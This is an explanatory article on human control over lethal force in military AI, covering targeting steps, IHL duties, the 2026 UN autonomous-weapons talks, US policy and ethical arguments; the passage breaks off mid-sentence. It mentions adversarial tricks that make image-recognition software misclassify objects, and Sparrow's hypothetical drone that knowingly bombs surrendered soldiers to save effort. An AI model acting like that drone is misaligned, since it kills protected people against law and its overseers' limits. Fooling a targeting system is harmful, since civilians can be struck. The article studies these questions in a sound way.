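# Human judgement before lethal force: control points, decision thresholds and bias in military AI and threat scoring

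## What the terms mean and how a target is found, chosen and attacked

Human control over lethal force is the question of which decisions in an attack a person has to make and which steps a machine may carry out alone. It is older than artificial intelligence. A landmine explodes under whoever treads on it, and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980, finds and shoots at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Such guns have so far fired mainly at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Machine learning, which trains software to recognise things from examples, now lets armies automate the search for many more kinds of target in more crowded places. In the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets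 a day, a pace that Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy connects with AI-driven target generation in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*

The same question applies to other irreversible acts, such as releasing a chemical agent or launching a nuclear missile. It also applies to software that gives each person a threat score, a number expressing how likely they are to be dangerous.

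### One strike, step by step

Suppose an army is looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher that fired last night from farmland near a village. The hunt has nine steps, and software can do some of the work in each.

| Step | What software can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick vehicle-sized shapes out of hours of drone video | Choose where the drones look |
| Identify | Match shape, heat and radio signals with a stored description of the launcher | Look at the picture and ask what else it might be |
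| Nominate | Rank the vehicle against other candidates | Put it forward as a target, or leave it |
| Verify | Check whether separate sources place the launcher at the same spot | Judge whether the sources deserve belief and whether the vehicle is a lawful target |
| Weigh civilian harm | Estimate the blast area and the number of people inside it | Decide whether that harm would be excessive for what the strike would gain |
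| Approve | Hold the order until someone signs it | Give or refuse the order |
| Launch | Compute the aim and time the shot | Fire, wait or call it off |
| Final approach | Steer onto the vehicle, even after the radio link fails | Watch the video and divert the weapon while the link lasts |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Establish who was hurt and whether to strike again |

In practice, the stages in the middle rows of the table involve more checks than it shows. In NATO's targeting cycle, as Sari describes it, the alliance's governing council first approves the kinds of target that may be considered. Analysts then list candidates and check whether the intelligence behind them is accurate and current. Reviewers consider whether each candidate is a lawful target and, later, whether the civilian harm would be proportionate. Even after a target is approved, the crew still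 needs positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty just before firing that the thing in front of them is a valid target. If the launcher appears unexpectedly and may leave within minutes, staff run the same checks in a compressed form called dynamic targeting, and they may know less about the target when the crew fires.

Sari finds automated tools at every stage of this cycle but no system that performs the whole selection. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data, for example to confirm that a flagged telephone is at a particular address. Judging whether a source is credible has proved harder to automate, because people struggle to write that judgement down as rules. The final steps were automated much earlier. CNAS (2021), a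 Washington think tank, reports that as computers shrank, the US military automated functions such as cueing targets to operators, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in on the target.

A control point is a step at which the process stops unless an authorised person allows it to continue. In the imagined strike, approval is a control point, but watching the video during the final approach is not, because the missile arrives if the operator does nothing. Approval would no longer be a control point if the army set its software to release the weapon after thirty seconds unless someone objected, even if an officer were still assigned to that step.

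### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, bears most heavily on the steps of verifying and weighing. It imposes three duties on those who plan or carry out an attack:

- Distinction: aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property.
- Proportionality: do not attack even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain.
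- Precautions: do everything feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking that the target is what it seems to be.

If the launcher stands beside a farmhouse, distinction permits an attack on the launcher. Whether the attack is proportionate depends on who is in the house and how much the launcher matters. Precautions might mean waiting an hour for the truck to move. The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military targets, so, as Sari points out, someone has to verify the target before weighing the harm to civilians.

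The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this law, holds that people must make these judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes from this that before using a weapon that finds its own targets, a commander must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful. This applies across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active.

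Verification can fail in two ways. A false positive is a person or object wrongly marked as a target, such as a hay lorry taken for the launcher. A false negative is a real target that the search misses. How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything screened. If two of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the base rate is 0.2%.

### Remote control, decision support and autonomous weapons

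With a remotely piloted drone, a distant pilot looks through the camera, picks the target and fires. Software may keep the aircraft level or on course, but this kind of autonomy does not affect the choice of target.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the order to attack to a person. Maven and Habsora are both decision-support systems, so at least one human decision separates their output from any attack. That separation exists in law but can be slight in practice. Sari observes that some automated processes may reduce the operator's role to confirming what is on the screen.

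An autonomous weapon, which need not use AI, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Before activating it, people store a target profile in it, which is the set of sensor signs (shape, heat, signal, behaviour) that the weapon treats as a target. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches the profile. The ICRC stresses that the user therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

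The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both home on radar emissions, but a person chooses the specific target only with the HARM. A crew fires the HARM at an air-defence radar they have already picked, and the missile follows the radar's emissions to improve its aim. The Harpy flies over an area, compares any radar signal it receives with a library of hostile ones, and dives on any radar that matches, so a person has chosen only the category of target and the area.

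Specialists disagree about whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated ones. Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine merely reacts to contact and does not select among possible targets. He reports that governments in the UN talks widely exclude them too, because a separate treaty protocol already covers mines.

A drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 is harder to classify. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), Russian operators directed the drone towards the station, and its onboard image-recognition software then appears to have picked out a specific object there, probably the propane tanks. If the target was the whole station, people chose it and the software only refined the aim, but if it was the tanks, the software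 chose it. The strike's category therefore depends on how large a "target" is, and the definition gives no rule for deciding that.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers also classify systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or supervises the attacks. Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal categories, and a single aircraft can move between them. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, who can intervene in a mission the drone could otherwise complete alone. Yet according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes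 the final decision on each target. That puts the person in the loop, through policy and settings that an army could change.

Being in the loop differs in kind from being on or out of the loop, because only it has a control point for every attack. The other two differ only in degree. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, illustrates this with a sentry gun that, once a commander switches it on, fires at anything that moves within a set area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop even though the commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and attacks targets by itself and a human monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine.

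A ship's missile defence shows how the degree of human control can vary with the speed and number of targets. Suppose the gun's radar detects objects three kilometres away and the operator needs five seconds to notice a mistake and press the stop button. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes a minute to arrive, so the operator has time to think and cancel. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes ten seconds, and the gun has to open fire well before it arrives. With the same equipment, the operator is on the loop against the drone but very nearly out of it against the missile. If six missiles arrive at once, the operator's supervision is nominal.

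American usage blurs the same distinction. The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates "out of the loop" with the Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons and contrasts that category with supervised weapons. But the Pentagon's definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote in full in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so supervised weapons also count as autonomous under it.

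### Paragraph 25 and its unclear edge

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus. Paragraph 25 describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of engaging it "in a way that results in loss of life", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

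The phrase "operating together" leaves unclear which components count as part of a weapon system. Earlier drafts said "functionally integrated", which limited the description to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. The chair of the talks said the new phrase means the same thing in words that delegations find easier to agree on, but Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The old wording excluded such a station, but the new wording may include it. Networks make the boundary harder to draw, because one sensor may spot a target, a computer confirm it and another unit fire, and an hour later the roles may have changed. Nobody could then list in advance which components make up "the weapon". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977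 treaty on the laws of war, requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, and under the new wording that review might extend to radars and software that are not weapons.

"Capable of" widens the description again. According to a United Nations transcript of the talks, the official reading is that the words apply to everything after them, and that a system's intended purpose and main function do not matter. Lundgren and Wood object that this covers too much, because even an interceptor built only to destroy missiles is capable of causing death if its debris falls on a town. They also object that the wording leaves out broken weapons, which strictly are not capable of anything, and they would add "if properly functioning".

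The capability test also fits poorly with how armies use such systems. The Altius can run a whole mission alone, so paragraph 25 seems to cover it even when an operator approves every shot. A June 2026 draft, however, excluded any system for which the people carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets", and the paragraph's final version still refers to a "specific group of targets". How tightly people must define that group remains open. Just Security tests the Pentagon's similar phrase with the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts them one at a time across the area, it is doubtful that the commander chose those targets in any useful sense.

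Paragraph 25 is a working description and binds no state. The experts adopted it in a report that had been weakened before adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the references removed, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The members did not authorise the experts to negotiate a binding treaty.

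## The rival standards for human control and judgement

In September 2026, every government in the UN talks accepted that obeying the law of war requires human control and judgement. They still disagree about how much control a person must have, at which moment, and whether outsiders should have any say. Most of the argument since 2013 has been about four phrases, and a weapon can satisfy one and fail another.

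### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. It called for such control over every individual attack and left governments to decide what "meaningful" should require.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes tried to fill the gap in a 2016 briefing paper. They started from two cases that they expected almost everyone to reject: a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts, with no grasp of what is going on. To exclude both, they asked for:

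- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will act
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene
- a person who answers for the result.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the whole system, including people and procedures, responds to the moral reasons of those who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may justly hold them responsible for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so an unwatched weapon could meet both if it reliably held its fire for the reasons its commander would.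 Even if an operator approves every shot, the system fails tracing if nobody involved understands how the software goes wrong.

The usual complaint about "meaningful human control" is that it is too broad. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, observes that some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count the engineer who coded part of the targeting software years earlier. He also objects that a user can have all the means of control, such as a kill switch, but no duty to use them, and may never do so. He would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", which requires the operator to be present, conscious and undistracted. An interface could encourage this by making the operator check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. An army can log whether the operator made that check, but it is much harder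 to establish afterwards whether the operator was paying attention, so "mindful" may only replace one vague standard with another.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* defends the wide reading, treating control as a series of judgements by different people. Developers choose the training data and design the screen, commanders decide where and for how long a weapon may operate, and operators guide, observe and terminate. Operators come last and in some ways have the least control, because they may be tired, overloaded or slower than the machine. This account is realistic about how armies work, but people make judgements in designing every weapon, so every weapon would meet the loosest version of this standard. The essay acknowledges this problem and calls for states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when.

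### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says that such weapons must be designed to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A weapon therefore complies if its design leaves room for judgement. This wording does not require a person to approve each target. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition.

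The duties attached to it are more definite. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Those who authorise its use must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war.

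The directive also has a control point, but it applies to the type of weapon, not the strike. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it again before it reaches the troops. If the military later substantially changes the algorithms, the kind of target or the environment, the weapon needs both approvals again. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, so a ship's anti-missile gun needs no senior approval, but a drone that hunts for vehicles by itself does.

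### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

This phrase comes from the UN talks. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts as it stood in December 2025, such judgement and control "is needed to ensure the use and effects" of these weapons comply with international law. The draft then lists what states should do:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and ethical considerations receive due regard.
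- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.
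- Keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

Nearly all of this concerns limits that people set before launch. Even the measure on deactivation does not require an operator who can reach the weapon in flight, because its "and/or" wording allows a self-destruct timer instead.

The clause's position in the draft also mattered. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1*, the chair moved it from the part that restates existing law to the part with obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested that the clause added to existing law, which several governments deny.

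### Good faith human judgement and care

At the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports the American argument that this wording reflects the flexible standard in Pentagon policy and still satisfies the law of war.

"Good faith" and "care" describe a person's conduct, while "control" describes a relation between a person and a machine, which an inspector could in principle test for without knowing what anyone believed. The American preference has some basis in existing law, because lawyers judge a commander on what he knew or should have found out at the time, not on hindsight. But a standard of good faith alone places no requirement on the weapon itself.

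### One munition over a town

Suppose a brigade sends a loitering munition over the eastern half of a town. The munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. Its target profile is a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The commander limits it to four square kilometres, forty minutes and one attack. A reconnaissance flight at dawn showed the area almost empty. An operator receives video and can call off an attack, but tall buildings sometimes block the radio link.

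The munition counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system under paragraph 25 of the experts' report. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record, hours before the report's adoption, that "specific group of targets" means a group the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people choose only a category, here "rocket launchers", and the machine picks targets within it, the weapon is still covered.

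The attack at noon could happen in three ways. In the first, the link holds and the operator watches the attack. In the second, the link has failed and nobody on the commander's side knows that families have returned to the street to collect their belongings. In the third, the families are there too, but the commander ignored a warning that they were returning.

| Standard | Link holds, street empty | Link fails, families have returned unnoticed | Commander ignored a warning |
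|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Disputed: the operator can veto the attack but does not approve it | Fails | Fails |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Passes, if senior officials approved the weapon for this use | Probably passes | The weapon passes, but the commander breaches the duty of care |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Passes | Doubtful | Fails |
| Good faith human judgement and care | Passes | Passes | Fails |

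The third version violates all four standards in some way, while the first is a problem only under a strict reading of "meaningful". The standards differ mainly on the second, where nobody lied or was careless but civilians may still die.

The munition fails Roff and Moyes's conditions because the commander's information is hours old and nobody can intervene. It also fails the tracking condition unless it can recognise people in the street and hold fire in response. Under the directive, the result depends on the conditions the commander set. If he required an empty street, the munition must stop or request human input when it detects people, but if he set only an area and a time, it has stayed within his intentions. The Lieber Institute reads the directive more strictly, as requiring that people be able to intervene and override when necessary, and expects a loitering munition in a city to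 need more live human input than a defensive gun. The directive doesn't specify how much, so two American commanders could reach opposite answers in good conscience.

Under the UN draft, the commander's limits on area, time, target type and number all count in his favour, but he must also have been able to adequately anticipate the effects. A dawn flight might be enough for a town under evacuation, but would be far too little for one where people come home at midday. The good-faith standard is the easiest to apply, and he meets it because he checked, believed the district was empty and had no reason to doubt it.

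### What became of paragraph 36

By the last week of the talks, the clause on human control was in paragraph 36 of the chair's draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists its elements: a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess legal and ethical compliance; limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of attacks; assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters; and a means of deactivating the weapon.

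The final text keeps the core requirement but changes the wording from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch had wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns, since "control" alone might mean control by a machine. Greece also preferred the old order but, according to the United Nations transcript, told the meeting that it could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

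The deletions matter more. Human Rights Watch lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to every body of international law other than IHL. Without the references to design and development, the duties begin only once a weapon exists, although much of what an operator can later control depends on engineers' choices years earlier. Limiting the law to IHL leaves out human rights law, which Human Rights Watch had wanted the text to mention.

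The rule that a weapon may not change its own mission seems to have been dropped very late. On the final evening, Turkey was still giving its interpretation of paragraph 36D, which dealt with mission parameters. A week later, at the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France said that limits on a system changing its mission parameters were among the points that were missing or needed more work. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

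Human Rights Watch does not say which deletions Russia, the United States or other states requested. Austria said only that "a few delegations" had proposed some fundamental changes at the last minute.

The munition over the town could probably satisfy the final text more easily than the draft. Italy said at the same meeting that people may exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". On that reading, a commander who sets the area and time before launch has already exercised control, even if the link fails.

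### Why the governments disagree

According to the Lieber Institute, three arguments recur in every American intervention:

- IHL already demands human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions, so a new definition adds nothing.
- A fixed threshold would handicap forces that obey it against enemies who do not.
- Accountability already lies with commanders, operators and those who approve weapons, and too much attention to technical control over machines can obscure this.

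The argument about enemies works better against unilateral restraint than against a treaty, because a treaty would bind the enemies who joined it. Verifying what software does inside a drone would be very hard, however. The argument from existing law is stronger. If the law already requires a person to weigh civilian harm, a weapon that makes this impossible is already unlawful. Yet a week after the report's adoption, the American delegation said that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, and for governments to share their practice voluntarily. This position is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is clear enough, but it is consistent with the view that a treaty would be premature.

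Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does. It called human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Other governments would then have no basis for saying that a state's control was too weak.

Turkey joined the consensus but read its conditions into the United Nations record. It does not accept that "control" and "human judgment" create standards beyond existing IHL, or that they require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a machine may navigate and protect itself within limits that a person authorised. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it fears that words such as "must" could indirectly bind it to that treaty's duties. It also opposes using the text as a step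 towards a binding instrument and does not want to share source code or training data.

Austria holds that humans must always remain in control. It argues that many different national interpretations would undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a fixed aim would not settle the questions the last round left open. It therefore wanted the November conference to order negotiations on a protocol. Britain, where the phrase "meaningful human control" began, was more guarded. Its 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". At the September meeting it welcomed the report and a new mandate but did not say what form control should take.

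### The October vote and the November conference

By early September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them belong to the weapons convention, more than half of its 128 members. In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. A News reported that 163 states backed the resolution.

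Neither majority could decide the matter in Geneva, because the convention works by consensus. At the review conference in November, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Procedural disputes also prevented the formal review of the convention for which the delegates had met. The delegates compromised on a new mandate for the experts, covering 2027 and 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Red Cross, whose own proposals go further, called it a missed opportunity.

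Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as another place to negotiate. A treaty made there would not need every government's consent, but those with the most advanced weapons could decline to sign. South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work between forums, although South Africa favours negotiations.

### American policy in 2026

While American diplomats were defending "appropriate levels" in Geneva, the US government was reconsidering the directive the phrase comes from. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads the order as a sign that the Defense Department would reassess its earlier restraints.

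Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused. It wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts, and Anthropic sued.

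Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for approving fully autonomous weapons but does not forbid them, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter standard than American policy contains. Both sides could say that they wanted lawful use, and their dispute was partly over whether a supplier may set a stricter standard. The Lieber Institute reports that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that refers to the existing policy requirements for human control. How much protection the agreement gives depends on whether it refers to the 2023 directive or to whatever replaces it.

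In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The doctrine says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That response is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine was describing future practice.

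On 5 June, Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that to keep up with what AI can do. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could weaken the safeguards against friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident so that the host country restricts American use of its bases (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

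The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new directive was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. However, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nothing has changed, given how the Pentagon handled its targeting doctrine.

Congress has meanwhile tried to put the standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for a guarantee of this kind, as reported by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Unlike the directive, the draft spells out much of what judgement needs. By Liang's account, a weapon would have to

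- allow human supervision, with a way to intervene or terminate
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also write the senior review into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The munition over the town would be harder to allow under these rules than under the directive, because an operator cannot intervene through a dead radio link. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it aims to set conditions on them rather than reduce their number. The House version would only require the Pentagon to update its directive, taking many of the same issues into account.

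Neither version had become law by late November. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but a Senate motion to begin debate had failed on 14 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes that work as still under way. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the human-judgement provisions are largely based, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. A lapse might therefore only delay the rules.

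The limited evidence on whether people apply such rules is discouraging. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, which is less binding than a directive. The office that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

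The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for either text. Hegseth announced it on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as its start date. Creating such a command normally takes an act of Congress, and the Senate's draft bill would provide for a similar one. But according to the memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if no law passes. The command could therefore open on schedule even if the Senate's rules on human judgement lapse with the bill.

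## Arguments for requiring a person to decide to kill

Diplomats who argue over the standards for human control mostly assume that a person should have some part in a decision to kill. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to explain why a person should. Their five main arguments rest on law, responsibility, dignity, right reasons and restraint, and they support different kinds of control. One may require that a person approve every target, another only that a person be able to stop an attack, and another only that people set limits before launch.

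All five arguments must account for the possibility that machines will become better than soldiers at avoiding mistakes. Suppose trained soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrongful because they hit people who are not lawful targets or do excessive harm to civilians. On the same missions, a machine carries out only 10 wrongful attacks. These invented figures make it possible to test each argument against a machine that is clearly safer.

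### Arkin's case for the machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the case for building such machines in the 2000s. It has four steps:

1. *Soldiers often break the laws of war.* Arkin began from their poor record, which few of his critics deny.
2. *A machine is free of some of the causes.* It feels no fear, anger or frustration. It also has no life to protect, so an army can give it stricter rules about when to fire. A soldier at a checkpoint may have a second to decide whether an approaching car holds a bomb, while a robot could wait and find out. Machines make mistakes of their own, however. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software have got it to take a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, which even a terrified soldier would not do. Arkin himself called the remaining technical problems "daunting", and telling targets apart reliably was one of them.
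3. *Machines could therefore make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers do.* Some lawyers think that autonomous weapons will never be able to obey IHL. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, call them "techno-pessimists" and compare the weapons with human soldiers. That is the comparison Arkin needs, because his machine only has to be better than the people it replaces.
4. *If an army leaves such a machine unused, civilians die whom it could have spared.* The American lawyer Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, gives this step a legal form. IHL already obliges an attacker to choose, among the weapons that would do the job, the one likely to harm the fewest civilians. If states banned autonomous weapons, a commander could lawfully use a more harmful weapon under human control, because nothing better would be available.

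The last step depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. The soldiers were wrong in 2% of attacks and the machine in 1%, so if soldiers would have made 1,000 attacks, the machine does less harm in total only if armies use it for fewer than 2,000. At 2,500 attacks, it would make 25 wrongful ones, compared with the soldiers' 20. Critics have long worried that weapons that spare an army's own troops will make war easier to wage, and the pace of American strikes on Iran suggests that faster targeting can also lead to more strikes.

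Arkin's reasoning also allows for using a person and a machine together. Software and people make different mistakes, so a person may notice some of the software's at a glance. If a reviewer could stop six of a machine's ten wrongful attacks, the aim of saving civilians would favour keeping the reviewer. How many mistakes reviewers catch would have to be measured.

### Law: weighing civilian harm

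Human Rights Watch made the legal argument in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban, and Schmitt wrote his article in reply.

1. *The rule of proportionality forbids excessive harm to civilians.* Both sides accept it.
2. *Deciding what is excessive takes a value judgement, because lives and military gain have no common unit.* Schmitt largely agrees. Some armed forces already estimate civilian deaths from a weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. But the estimate only determines how senior the approving officer must be. That officer still has to judge what the target is worth, which changes over time. Five expected deaths might be acceptable for a command post early in a war and excessive for the same post when the enemy is close to defeat.
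3. *Software cannot make that judgement.* Schmitt doubted that software would soon assess military gain well, but he thought it might not need to. Before launch, a commander could fix the most civilian harm that the machine may cause in destroying one tank, and set that limit very low. The software could then adjust it by rules that people wrote, for example allowing more harm if the tank belongs to a large formation or is heading for the front.
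4. *So a person has to decide on each attack.* Schmitt rejects this conclusion. In his example a person has already judged the limit acceptable, and IHL holds people and machines alike to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection. A commander who sends the machine where excessive harm is likely has broken the rule himself.

Schmitt's solution works only while the commander's valuation of the target stays accurate. If the enemy begins to surrender an hour after launch, the tank may be worth almost nothing, and a limit that was reasonable at launch could then permit a crime. Schmitt accepts that operators must be able to adjust the limits as the war changes, but this is hard once a weapon has lost its radio link. His doubt about software is now dated, because a language model can write a reasoned assessment of what a target is worth, though it is unclear whether a commander who adopts that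 assessment has made any judgement of his own.

The safer machine weakens the third premise, that software can't apply the rule in practice. To count the machine's wrongful attacks, someone has to judge which ones did excessive harm, and by that human standard it does better than soldiers. Defenders of the legal argument can still cite the Red Cross's view that the law places this duty on people, who may not hand it over even to a machine that would perform it better. But a commander who sets a careful limit for a short mission could reasonably claim to have performed the duty himself.

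### Responsibility: who answers for the death

Andreas Matthias coined the phrase "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His examples were civilian. In one, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can answer that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody could have predicted what it would do.

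The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an intelligent drone that knowingly bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument against such weapons goes as follows:

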